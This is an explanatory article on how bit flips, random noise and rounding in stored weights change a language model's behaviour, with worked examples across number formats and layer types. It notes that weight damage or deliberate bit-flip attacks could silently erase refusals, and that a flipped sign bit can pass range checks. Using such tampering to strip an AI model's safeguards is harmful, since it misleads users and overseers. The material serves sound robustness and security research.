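# Sensitivity of neural network weights to bit flips and parameter noise

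## How weights store behavior and the three ways they go wrong

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes mostly from a long list of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets these numbers by showing the network many examples, measuring its errors, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights, which store its grammar, factual knowledge and arithmetic skill. They also store its dispositions, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb, because developers instill these through further training that changes the same weights.

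A computer stores each weight as a pattern of 0s and 1s, which can change after training in three ways. A hardware fault can turn a 0 into a 1. Imprecise hardware, or a researcher running an experiment, can add a little noise to every weight. Companies also round weights on purpose, because a model whose weights use fewer bits runs faster and fits on cheaper machines. Researchers study weight sensitivity by measuring how much each of these changes affects a network's behavior.

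### From weights to words

In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton describe a network as many simple processing elements, called units, that send one another excitatory and inhibitory signals. In a modern network, each signal is a number called an activation. A unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection and adds up the products. The network computes new activations for every input, but the weights stay the same.

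A linear layer does this for many neurons at once. This is usually written y = Wx, where x is the list of incoming activations, W is a table of weights with one row per neuron, and y is the list of results. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. If one weight is wrong by an amount e, its neuron's output is wrong by e times the activation that the weight multiplies. The same faulty weight can therefore have no effect on an input where that activation is zero, but do a lot of harm on another input.

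A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of activations. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's list separately. Both parts consist largely of linear layers with simple nonlinear functions in between, and both add their results to each list instead of replacing it. A final linear layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and each token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation.

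Only differences between scores matter here. Suppose the two leading tokens score 3.2 and 3.0. The gap of 0.2, called the margin, makes the first about 1.2 times as likely as the second, and an error of 0.3 on either score can swap their order. The same error could not swap them if the first token led by 10. A swap, such as "Sure" for "Sorry" at the start of an answer, can also change the rest of the answer, because the chosen token becomes part of the input for every later token.

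Researchers most often judge a damaged language model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text. If the model gives the N tokens of a passage probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). Perfect prediction gives 1, and a model that splits its probability evenly among 50 tokens at every step gets 50. Refusal rate, which is measured separately, is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Testers send the model a fixed list of such requests and label the replies.

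Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose a model gives each token in a 1,000-token passage a probability of 25%, for a perplexity of 4. If damage to the weights cuts one token's probability a hundredfold, perplexity rises to about 4.02, a change too small to notice. But if that token is the first word of a refusal, its probability has dropped to 0.25%, and the model will almost never refuse.

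### Flips, noise and rounding

A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. It affects one weight, or a handful, and leaves billions of others exact. The size of the error depends on which bit changes. Some bits hold a number's fine digits and others set its magnitude, so one flip may alter a weight of 0.01 imperceptibly while another makes it enormous. Flips can happen by accident, but an attacker who can cause them can also choose which bits to flip.

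Random noise changes every weight by a small amount. Experimenters usually draw the errors independently from a normal distribution centered on zero, whose standard deviation sets the strength of the noise. The total effect is fairly predictable, even though the error on any particular weight is not. Researchers can study it easily by drawing fresh noise as often as needed and averaging the results.

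Rounding error comes from quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits by moving it to one of a few permitted values, usually the nearest. Like noise, rounding error is small and affects nearly every weight. Unlike noise, it is fixed once a particular build, such as a 4-bit copy of a model, has been made. If rounding turns a close decision into a wrong one, every user who sends that input to that build gets the same wrong result. Testers can look for such errors before release, but they can't look for a bit flip that will happen later in a data center.

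### Why small errors tend to cancel

A network can survive noise on all of its weights at once, and a single neuron shows why. Suppose the neuron has 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, and every weight carries 0.001 of useful signal. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight leaves each one with ten times as much noise as signal, so each is nearly useless on its own.

Noise affects the sum much less. The signals all have the same sign, so they add up to 4,096 × 0.001, or about 4.1. The noise terms are as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so the total noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. The signal is more than six times that, and the chance that noise pushes the total below zero is less than one in ten billion.

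In general, the signal grows with the number of inputs, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. With these values, the two are equal at 100 inputs. Below that, the noise exceeds the signal, which means much of the protection comes from having many inputs.

This example is a favorable case, and small changes to it make the result much less reassuring. If a bit flip turns one of the weights into 1,000, the total jumps by 1,000, and the other 4,095 weights, which contribute 4.1 in total, cannot offset it. If the noise stays the same but one input is 100 times larger than the rest, the noise on that input's weight contributes about 1.0, more than the noise on all the other weights combined.

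Rounding can cause damage when its errors add up instead of canceling. If the permitted values are 0.035 apart and the weights fall evenly across the gaps, rounding produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.01, the same as the noise. But if every weight were exactly 0.001, they would all round to zero. Each error would be only a tenth the size of the typical noise, yet together they would erase the signal, which the noise could not do, because they would all go in the same direction. Real weights vary far more than this, so their rounding errors usually go in both directions, but they aren't guaranteed to cancel as well as independent noise does.

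The effect of noise also depends on how the later computation uses the total. A margin of 4.1 is safe against noise of 0.64, but if the outcome depends on whether the total exceeds 3.9, the same noise reverses it nearly four times in ten.

### Graceful degradation

The belief that neural networks tolerate damage well comes from parallel distributed processing, a 1980s research program in which psychologists and computer scientists modeled thought as the joint work of many simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, explained that such a network can store a new item without erasing the old ones by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. The changes all help the new item, so their effects add up, but some help and others hinder an unrelated item, so their effects on it mostly cancel. The same arithmetic applied to the neuron above,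 except that the interference here comes from other memories rather than noise.

Each weight helps store many memories, so nobody can point to where a particular one is stored. Similar things also share storage. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also raise its estimate of how likely gorillas are to like them. One would therefore expect damage to affect related behaviors together.

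Rumelhart and McClelland drew the claim about damage from neurology in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the two-volume work that contains that chapter. Brain injuries suggested to them that no single neuron is essential to any mental process, and that performance gets gradually worse as more neurons die, with no critical point at which it breaks down. They called this graceful degradation and contrasted it with an ordinary computer program, which fails outright when it reaches a broken instruction. They considered graceful degradation a natural property of their models too.

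The analogy is weaker for weights. Losing a neuron removes at most what it used to contribute, but a corrupted weight can produce a signal thousands of times larger than any it produced before. The phrase also had a second meaning from the start. McClelland and colleagues used it for a small memory network that finds the right person from a description containing a mistake. All of that network's weights were intact, so its tolerance of bad input is not evidence about the effect of bad weights.

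Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski tested damage directly in a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's book. They built a Boltzmann machine, a network of on–off units that switch partly at random until the network settles into a stable pattern. They trained it to link 20 made-up three-letter words to 20 arbitrary "meanings", each a pattern over 30 features, through a middle layer of 20 units. The trained network got every feature right 99.3% of the time. Hinton and Sejnowski then added noise to the weights going into and out of the middle layer, which had an average magnitude of 21.5. Noise drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 lowered the score only to 98.0%. Noise between −22 and 22, which moved each weight by about half its size on average, lowered it to 64.3%.

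They also removed the middle units one at a time. With a slower, more careful settling procedure, the intact network scored 99.9% and the damaged versions got 98.6% of 10,000 tests right. The network therefore degraded gracefully, but in 83 of the 140 errors it produced the exact meaning of a different word, usually one that shared a letter with the input.

Hinton and Sejnowski had predicted this. The connections among the meaning units pull any nearly correct pattern back to the closest familiar one, which repairs slight damage. When the disturbance is too great, they can pull the network to the wrong familiar pattern instead. A check that only tested whether the output was a legitimate meaning would have passed all 83. Language models do not settle into stored patterns in this way, so we can infer little about them from the proportion. But the experiment shows that a damaged network can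 produce wrong output that looks normal.

In the same chapter, Hinton and Sejnowski argued that minor damage leaves the coarse structure of what a network has learned intact, but that fine distinctions are very sensitive to it. Later summaries of graceful degradation tend to omit this warning. If the argument holds more widely, how well a behavior survives damage depends on whether it relies on coarse structure or fine distinctions.

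Networks also tolerate damage better when they have spare capacity. In another chapter, James McClelland calculated that a simple associative memory's ability to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones is proportional to the square root of the share of connections that survive. About 71% of that ability remains after half the connections are destroyed, and 50% after three quarters are. The decline is smooth, but a network that already holds as many associations as it can at a given standard of accuracy will miss that standard after any such loss. The only protection McClelland saw was to store fewer associations than the network can hold.

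Ordinary training does not reserve that slack. It reduces the errors of an intact network and does not penalize a correct answer for depending on a single weight. Engineers later derived how faults spread through multilayer feed-forward networks and concluded that these networks are not intrinsically fault tolerant, and that even some of the simplest and most common faults can make them fail. They looked instead for conditions under which adjusting the weights could compensate for a fault. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) still repeated the older view, counting intrinsic fault tolerance among the most important features of neural networks.

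Part of this disagreement is about whether to judge a network by average or worst-case damage. A network may lose very little accuracy on average across all possible single faults, yet be ruined by one of them. People worried about stray errors in a large fleet of machines will care about both measures, while those worried about an attacker will care mostly about the worst case.

### Gradual, visible or silent

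Damage to a language model's weights can thus cause three kinds of failure. The model may get slightly worse at everything as the damage grows. It may start producing gibberish, which disrupts the service but prompts someone to restart it. Or it may keep writing fluent, sensible text while some of its decisions have changed. This last kind, a silent failure, is the most worrying because ordinary quality checks don't reveal it, so the model stays in use.

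Damage to the weights may affect a model's abilities differently from its values, meaning dispositions such as refusing harmful requests. Values could plausibly fail first, because developers usually add them late, with far less training than went into language itself, and a refusal may depend on a narrow margin at the first few tokens of a reply. But abilities could also fail first. Refusing an obviously dangerous request may be a coarse habit with a wide margin, while a long calculation needs every step to be right, so arithmetic would fail while refusals held. Perplexity is not enough to tell which fails first, and neither is refusal rate alone, because a model that produces gibberish also gives no harmful instructions. To find out, researchers need to measure both ability and refusal on the same damaged copy, at several levels of damage.

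## What a flipped bit does to a stored number

Flipping one bit can change a weight by less than a millionth of its value or multiply it by more than 10³⁸. The effect depends on which bit flips, whether it was a 0 or a 1, and the number format, which is the rule for turning bits into a number.

### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Developers train most language models in floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation in base 2. For example, 0.02 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. For this number, the format stores the sign in one bit, the power of two in the exponent bits, and the 0.28 in the mantissa bits. It doesn't store the 1 before the point, because every number has it except zero and a few extremely small ones.

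The 32-bit format, FP32, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) gives a stored number's value as (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × (1 + m/2²³), where s is the sign bit and e and m are the exponent and mantissa bits read as whole numbers. Subtracting 127 allows negative powers without a second sign bit. For 0.02, e is 121, or 01111001 in binary.

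FP16 and BF16 use half as much memory as FP32. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, and subtracts 15 from the stored exponent instead of 127. BF16 keeps all eight of FP32's exponent bits but has only seven mantissa bits, so it covers the same range with two or three significant digits. Two 8-bit formats, both called FP8, are also common. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, while E5M2 has five and two.

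In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) calculate the error from each kind of flip in BF16, and the same reasoning holds for other floating-point formats. Flipping the sign bit produces an error of twice the weight's size. Flipping a mantissa bit changes the weight by at most half its size, and each lower mantissa bit has half the effect of the one above it. Even flipping all the mantissa bits changes the weight by less than its own size.

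Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^p), where p is the bit's position, counted from 0 at the low end. Flipping the lowest bit therefore doubles or halves the weight, and flipping one of the next four changes it by a factor of 4, 16, 256 or 65,536. For the top bit of an eight-bit exponent, the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

### Integers with a scale factor

INT8 and INT4 store each weight as a whole number of eight or four bits. A scale factor shared by a group of weights converts these whole numbers back into ordinary values. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the scale is the size of the largest weight divided by 127 for INT8, or by 7 for INT4. Each weight is then divided by the scale and rounded to the nearest whole number.

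If the largest weight is 0.5, an INT8 step is about 0.0039, so a weight of 0.02 is stored as 5 and read back as 0.0197. Both formats use two's complement, in which the top bit of an 8-bit integer counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32 and so on down to 1, so 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the top bit subtracts 128 and gives −123, a weight of about −0.48.

The table follows 0.02 through each format, with a largest weight of 0.5 for the integers and no scale factor for the floating-point formats.

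| Format | Stored value | Sign bit flipped | Top exponent bit flipped | Lowest bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | 0.020000001 |
| BF16 | 0.02002 | −0.02002 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ | 0.02014 |
| FP16 | 0.02000 | −0.02000 | 1,311 | 0.01999 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 0.0195 | −0.0195 | 1,280 | 0.0156 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 0.0195 | −0.0195 | 5 | 0.0215 |
| INT8 | 0.0197 | −0.484 | no exponent | 0.0157 |
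| INT4 | 0 | −0.571 | no exponent | 0.0714 |

The number of exponent bits matters more than the total number of bits. FP16 and BF16 take up the same memory, but the worst flip is about 5 × 10³³ times larger in BF16. *Not All Errors Are Equal (2026)* ranks formats by how well language models recover from a flip, with quantized integers first, then FP16, FP32 and BF16, and attributes BF16's last place to its larger exponent field. That explains why BF16 does worse than FP16, but not why it does worse than FP32, which has just as many exponent bits. A likelier reason is that the top exponent bit is one of 16 bits in BF16 and one of 32 in FP32, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit it in BF16.

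*LLM-PRISM (2026)* ranks the formats differently, with FP8 the most resilient and BF16 more resilient than FP16. It studied permanent chip faults during training, which can recur throughout a run, so its ranking may not apply to a single flip in a finished model. It also suggests that BF16's layout limits the worst effect of a single corrupted bit, but the table shows the opposite for a stored weight.

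### Why the direction of the flip matters

Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, and flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. Enlarging a weight can be much more harmful because the resulting error can be almost any size, while the error from shrinking a weight is never greater than the weight itself.

In all five floating-point formats in the table, the top exponent bit is 0 for every number with a magnitude below 2. Nearly all the weights in a typical language model are well below that, so flipping their top exponent bit can only increase their magnitude. Even a weight of exactly zero becomes 2.

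The other exponent bits are much less dangerous for small weights. In FP32, the exponent of 0.02 is 01111001. Five of its bits are already 1, and flipping any of them shrinks the weight. Flipping the second-highest bit, for example, gives about 10⁻²¹, which is effectively zero. Of the three 0 bits, flipping the top one gives 6.8 × 10³⁶, but flipping the other two gives only 0.32 and 0.08. More generally, if a weight's magnitude is below 2, any single flip outside the top exponent bit keeps it below 2.

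A weight above 2 has several exponent bits that can do great damage when flipped, while a small weight has one. For example, the exponent of 3 in FP32 is 10000000. Flipping the top bit shrinks the number almost to zero, but flipping any of the other seven bits enlarges it. The highest of these turns 3 into about 5.5 × 10¹⁹, the next into 1.3 × 10¹⁰, and the next into 196,608.

Research on scientific simulations found this pattern before it was studied in language models. *Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance (2013)* modeled single bit flips in floating-point numbers and tested more than ten billion random lists of numbers. Errors were smallest when the values were below 1, and rescaling data into that range made large, undetectable errors less likely. Flipping the top bit can still cause a large error after rescaling, but the error is usually so extreme that a simple check can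 catch it.

### Infinity and NaN

FP32, FP16 and BF16 reserve the all-1s exponent for special values. If the mantissa is zero, the value is infinity. Otherwise it is NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations with no answer, such as zero divided by zero.

A single flip can produce infinity or NaN. In FP32, the number 1.5 has the exponent 01111111 and a nonzero mantissa. Flipping the top exponent bit makes the exponent all 1s, so 1.5 becomes NaN. The same happens to every number between 1 and 2. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) mentions infinity as a possible result of a top-exponent flip in BF16, but this flip produces infinity only when the weight is exactly 1 or −1. Most weights are smaller than 1 in magnitude, and they become large but finite.

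NaN is easier to notice because any sum or product that includes it is also NaN, even a product with zero. A NaN weight therefore ruins its neuron's output on every input. Infinity is nearly as disruptive, since infinity times zero and infinity minus infinity both give NaN. One quick test finds either value, and training software commonly runs it on the measured error. *LLM-PRISM* describes how the software skips an update to the weights when that error is infinite or NaN.

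*ATTNChecker (2024)*, which presents a method for catching faults during training, uses the term "near-INF" for values that are finite but far too large. It notes that no fixed rule identifies them, because a size that is suspicious in one computation may be normal in another. The 1,311 in the FP16 row is about 65,000 times too large, but it is a valid number, so software that checks only for NaN and infinity will miss it.

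Bit flips in BF16 are often easy to notice because they produce such extreme values. The format's upper limit is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so multiplying a weight of 6.8 × 10³⁶ by an activation above 50 overflows to infinity. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models (2026)*, which studied models that control robots from camera images and instructions, found that ten or more random flips in BF16 produced NaNs. Most of these NaNs probably came from overflow during the computation, because few weights are large enough for a flip to turn them into NaN directly.

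Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) discuss deliberate tampering in *SBFA*, using the example of an FP16 weight of 0.5 in a layer whose weights all lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the weight to 32,768, which a check of the layer's range would catch. Flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5, which is within the range and would pass the check.

### Why integers bound the damage

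Flipping a bit in an integer weight adds or subtracts a fixed number of steps, whatever the weight's value, whereas flipping an exponent bit in a floating-point weight multiplies it. The largest change in INT8 is 128 steps, just over the size of the largest weight in the group. Every eight-bit pattern also represents an ordinary number, so no flip in the integer can produce infinity or NaN.

The damage can still be large compared with the original weight. The change from 0.02 to −0.48 reverses the sign and makes the weight about 24 times larger in magnitude. In INT4, a flip can push a weight slightly outside the original range, because the lowest integer is −8 but the scale is set for a minimum of −7. A weight of 0.02 therefore becomes −0.571, even though no weight in the group was larger than 0.5 in magnitude.

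In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) derive the expected squared error when each bit of a B-bit integer flips independently with a small probability p. The error is about p(4^B − 1)/3 squared quantization steps, which is 21,845p for INT8 and 85p for INT4. They conclude that lower precision makes a network more resilient.

Including the scale changes this comparison, because INT4 covers the same range in far fewer steps, each about 18 times as wide as an INT8 step. If the largest weight is 0.5, the expected squared error in the weight is about 0.34p for INT8 and 0.43p for INT4, so INT4 is slightly worse. INT4 does better only if its scale covers a narrower range, which is common in practice because 4-bit builds usually give each small group of weights its own scale. For example, if the largest weight in a group is 0.07, an INT4 step is 0.01, and flipping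 the top bit turns 0.02 into −0.06.

Quantized models usually keep a few small sets of parameters at high precision rather than as low-precision integers. These include biases, which are constants added to a neuron's output, and the weights of normalization layers, which keep activations at a steady size. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that a flip in one of these parameters did more harm on average than a flip in a quantized weight. Integer formats therefore limit the damage from flips in most of a quantized model's memory, but not all of it.

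### Flips in a shared scale factor

The scale factor is usually a floating-point number, so a flip in it isn't subject to the limit that integers place on the size of an error. In the INT8 example, the scale is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. If it is stored in FP32, flipping its top exponent bit changes it to about 1.3 × 10³⁶. The stored 5 then stands for about 6.7 × 10³⁶, and every other nonzero weight in the group grows by the same factor. If the scale is stored in FP16, the same flip makes the 5 stand for about 1,290. Flipping the scale's sign bit reverses the sign of every nonzero weight in the group.

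Some builds also store a zero-point, an integer that the computer subtracts from each stored weight before multiplying by the scale. A flipped bit in the zero-point shifts every weight in the group by the same amount in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel.

The number of weights that share a scale depends on the implementation. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses INT8 weights with one FP32 scale per output channel, so all the weights that feed a single neuron share a scale. If there are 4,096 of these weights, the scale takes up 32 of the 32,800 stored bits. A random flip therefore hits the scale about once in a thousand times, and its top exponent bit once in 32,800. In BF16, one random flip in 16 hits a top exponent bit.

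If every stored bit is equally likely to flip, quantization leaves many more copies of the model with no runaway weights, but the expected number of runaway weights stays about the same. BF16 has one dangerous top bit per weight, while the INT8 layer has one for every 4,096 weights. Flips in these bits are therefore 4,096 times less frequent in the INT8 layer, but each one can affect up to 4,096 weights at once.

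Other ways of compressing weights can spread a flip further. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models (2026)* measured how many weights changed after one flip in part of the language model Llama-3-8B. One weight changed without quantization, and 70 changed with AWQ, a widely used quantization method. In simulations of two schemes that rebuild weights from random number generator seeds, the damage carried over into later blocks. One flip changed 7.3 million weights in one scheme and 16.8 million in the other, nearly every weight in that part of the model.

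### Four-bit floating point

Recent chips support 4-bit formats in which groups of floating-point weights share a scale. *M2XFP (2026)* reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support the two main ones, MXFP4 and NVFP4. Both use one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit per weight, which gives the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. None of the 16 bit patterns represents infinity or NaN, so a flip in these four bits can't push the weight's magnitude above six times its scale. Integer weights are also bounded after a flip.

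In MXFP4, each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight, according to *CertiSum (2026)*. The scale has eight exponent bits and no mantissa, according to *Transforms for LLM Quantization (2026)*, so it is always a power of two. If the scale is 1/64, a weight of 0.02 rounds to 1.5/64, or 0.023. Flipping the weight's own top exponent bit raises it only to 6/64, or 0.094. Flipping the top bit of the scale multiplies all 32 weights by 2¹²⁸, so 0.023 becomes 8 × 10³⁶. Even flipping the lowest bit of the scale doubles or halves the whole block.

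NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 weights. According to *ReSET (2026)*, each block has a scale in the FP8 format E4M3, and there is an additional global scale in FP32. A flip in the top exponent bit of a block scale usually changes the block by a factor of 256, far less than in MXFP4. But if the scale is exactly 2, the flip changes it to 0, and all 16 weights become 0 too. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4 (2026)* describes the same result when a block's scale is so small that it rounds to zero. The global scale has eight exponent bits, so one flip there can multiply every weight that depends on it by 2¹²⁸.

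## How one wrong weight spreads through the network or dies out

The neuron in the earlier example has 4,096 inputs of 1 and weights of 0.001, so its correct total is about 4.1. If the top exponent bit of one weight flips in FP16, that weight alone becomes about 65.5. Whether a user sees a wrong word depends on how the rest of the network processes the neuron's incorrect total.

### Outlier channels

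A weight error Δw changes the neuron's output by Δy = x·Δw, where x is the input activation. For a weight error of 65.5, the output error is 65.5 when the input is 1, about 0.66 when it is 0.01, and 393 when it is 6.

Most activations in a language model are small, but in some layers a few positions, called outlier channels, have far larger values than their neighbors whatever the input text. A fault in a weight that multiplies one of these large values is much more dangerous than the same fault elsewhere.

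Liu and Chen found this by flipping random bits in an INT8 copy of OPT-125M, a small language model, and picking out runs in which the model collapsed. They then narrowed down the flips in those runs to single flips that could cause a collapse alone. The flips they traced all affected weights that multiply channel 706 of one layer, where activations come close to 6, while those in neighboring channels mostly stay within 0.2 of zero. A given weight error therefore produces an output error about 30 times larger when the weight multiplies channel 706 than when it multiplies a neighboring channel.

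One of these flips raised OPT-125M's perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. Liu and Chen also examined a flip that raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5.2 to 21,800, and another that raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 6.1 to 428,000. In both larger models, the flipped weight multiplied the most extreme of several thousand channels in its layer. All three models used INT8, so even the bounded error of an integer format can ruin a model if the activation is large enough. But Liu and Chen chose these flips because they were catastrophic, so they don't show how often a flip on an outlier channel does serious harm.

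### Spreading the outlier out

Liu and Chen's remedy, Rotated Robustness, mixes the channels so that no single weight multiplies the whole outlier. It uses an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length and satisfies QQᵀ = I. If X holds the activations and W the weights, then XW = (XQ)(QᵀW), so the layer's output stays the same apart from rounding. The software computes QᵀW once and stores it in place of W, then applies Q to the activations each time the model runs.

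The basic step replaces two activations a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which turns 6 and 0 into 4.24 and 4.24. Nine rounds of this spread a value of 6 over 512 channels, leaving about 0.27 in each. The outlier still reaches each neuron, but through 512 weights that each multiply a small share of it, so a flipped weight multiplies 0.27 instead of 6. To save time, the method mixes the most extreme channels fully and the others less.

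Liu and Chen measured the benefit of rotation by flipping about three bits in every 10,000 in four models, 1,000 times each. Without rotation, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity passed 100 in 3.4% of runs and reached 32,500. With rotation, it never rose above 8.43. The other three models failed only once or twice in 1,000 runs without rotation, so the absence of failures with it adds little evidence that rotation helps.

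QuaRot, an earlier rotation method meant to make quantization easier, did just as well in this test, so the protection seems to come more from rotation itself than from Liu and Chen's way of choosing channels. Their method did withstand a larger number of deliberately chosen flips on the smallest models. It added 5.2–14.1% to the time for processing prompts, compared with 13.9–68.2% for QuaRot, as well as 0.5–9.8% to the time for each generated token and less than 0.6% to storage. It doesn't protect the weights of normalization layers, because these layers scale each channel separately and the rotation would change what they compute.

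### Normalization and the residual stream

When a neuron's output is wrong, the error usually reaches the residual stream, the running list of activations to which every attention and feed-forward part adds its result. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) writes each addition as Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ + Fᵢ(RMSNorm(Hᵢ)), where H is the stream and F is one attention or feed-forward part. RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, multiplies a list h of d numbers by √d/‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

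Suppose the stream holds 4,096 values of size 1. Normalization leaves them unchanged. If a fault adds 0.5 to one of them, normalization barely changes the others. If the fault adds 65.5, normalization shrinks the others to 0.69 and the bad value to 46. If it adds 10,000, the others shrink to 0.006 and the bad value to 64. Normalization therefore caps the bad value at 64, however large the error, but it also shrinks every correct value by the same factor.

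Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, saw this effect when they put errors into the results of matrix multiplications in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The most sensitive layers were the attention part's output layer and the feed-forward part's down projection, which compresses that part's long internal list back to the residual stream's normal length. The results of both layers go into the residual stream and then into normalization. These layers tolerated many small errors but not even a few large ones.

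Because the stream is a running sum, an error stays in it unless a later part subtracts it. Sun and colleagues found that trained models do cancel some of their own values, called massive activations. One or two early parts add these extreme values for a few tokens, and they persist through most of the network until late parts add nearly equal values with the opposite sign. Later parts have not been trained to cancel a random error in this way. A small error can still shrink relative to the rest of the stream as later parts add their results.

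### Which layers correct errors

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li measured how often errors fade in practice. They flipped one bit at a time in three models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B) while the models ran thirteen tasks. Some flips changed a weight, and others changed a newly computed activation. Averaged over the three models, a flip at a random place lowered accuracy by at most 4.25 points on any multiple-choice task and 5.01 points on any math or coding task.

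Errors did the most harm in the last three or four blocks (a block is one attention part plus one feed-forward part). On ARC, a set of science questions, undamaged Phi got 85.2% right. Activation flips in any of the first 29 blocks lowered its score to between 81.3% and 82.2%, and flips in the last three lowered it to about 80.3%. Huang, Di and Li concluded that later blocks partly correct earlier errors, while errors near the end go almost directly into the token scores. Even early flips took three to four points off Phi's score, so the correction is far from complete.

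Xie and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which earlier layers were somewhat more vulnerable. They injected errors at a set rate across a whole block and always flipped a high bit, whereas Huang, Di and Li flipped one bit per run. Later blocks can probably absorb one modest error, but heavy damage near the start has more layers to spread through.

Both teams agree that the down projection is fragile. When Huang, Di and Li put errors into the down projection in Gemma's last block, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 85.0% to 74.6%. The layers that expand the list before the down projection were the most resilient. Huang, Di and Li suggest that expansion spreads an error out and compression concentrates it. A layer's position may matter as much as the change in size, because an error in the expanded list still passes through the down projection, whose weights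 divide it among thousands of outputs, while an error in the down projection's own result enters the stream undivided. Position would also explain why Xie and colleagues found the attention output layer sensitive, although it compresses nothing.

### Attention and expert routing

Attention limits some errors and spreads others. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head gives every earlier token a relevance score. The softmax function then turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, so a wrong score's share can't exceed 1, however large the score becomes. Xie and colleagues found that this limit confines errors in the scores. At worst, a head takes all its information from the wrong token.

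But attention also carries errors to later tokens. As a model processes a prompt, it fills a store called the KV cache with lists of numbers that later tokens will need. A faulty weight can corrupt these lists for the whole prompt, and every later token then draws on them. Xie and colleagues found that errors did more harm while a model was processing the prompt than while it was writing the answer, which they attribute to the cache.

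Flips in the cache itself lowered ARC scores by an average of 0.23 to 0.78 points in the three models that Huang, Di and Li tested, less than flips in the weights did. But the effect varied widely between layers. Phi scored 82.5% with flips in layer 8's part of the cache but only 73.3% with flips in layer 9's, and nobody has explained why.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which split the feed-forward part into many separate networks called experts. A small layer called the router picks a few experts for each token, and a faulty weight in any other expert has no effect on that token. Huang, Di and Li compared Phi-3.5-mini with a mixture-of-experts model from the same family. A flipped weight during prompt processing lowered the ordinary model's ARC score by 1.4 points and the mixture's by 0.7. Only 20–30% of the experts were active on these tasks. Flipped activations harmed the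 two models about equally, as expected, since the computer only calculates activations for experts in use.

The router is a weak point because its choice is all-or-nothing. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a slight error can send the token to the wrong one. Huang, Di and Li saw single router errors cause severe losses, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the parameters, so a random flip will rarely hit it.

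### From a wrong score to a wrong word

An error that persists through all the layers changes the final token scores. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the text stays the same unless the error is large enough to give a different token the highest score. That wrong token then becomes part of the input, and the error can grow again.

The effect of an error depends heavily on when it occurs. In multiple-choice tests, the first token usually decides the answer. Activation flips at that step lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.0% to 79.4%, while flips at later steps changed almost nothing because Phi had already answered. In longer answers, models recovered less often from early errors than from later ones. Huang, Di and Li also injected errors throughout the answer to one math problem. Errors at most steps had little effect on accuracy, but errors at two steps lowered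 it by as much as 10%. They suspect that such steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as a number in a calculation, rather than words like "the".

A flipped weight stays wrong until someone reloads the model, so it can change the output at every new token, whereas a flipped activation affects one pass through the network. On HumanEval, a coding test, the three models averaged 42.4% without a flip, 40.2% after an activation flip during prompt processing and 38.2% after a weight flip at the same stage.

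The position of the flipped bit mattered more than any of this. Phi scored 62.8% on BoolQ when the flip hit the top exponent bit of an FP16 activation, and at least 80.5% when it hit any other bit. Flipping the top exponent bit can make a value 65,536 times larger, and the network is much less able to tolerate that than most errors of ordinary size.

Some of the faulty output looked fluent. After some flips, the DeepSeek model switched from English to Chinese. A reader would notice the switch at once, but a check for well-formed text might not detect it.

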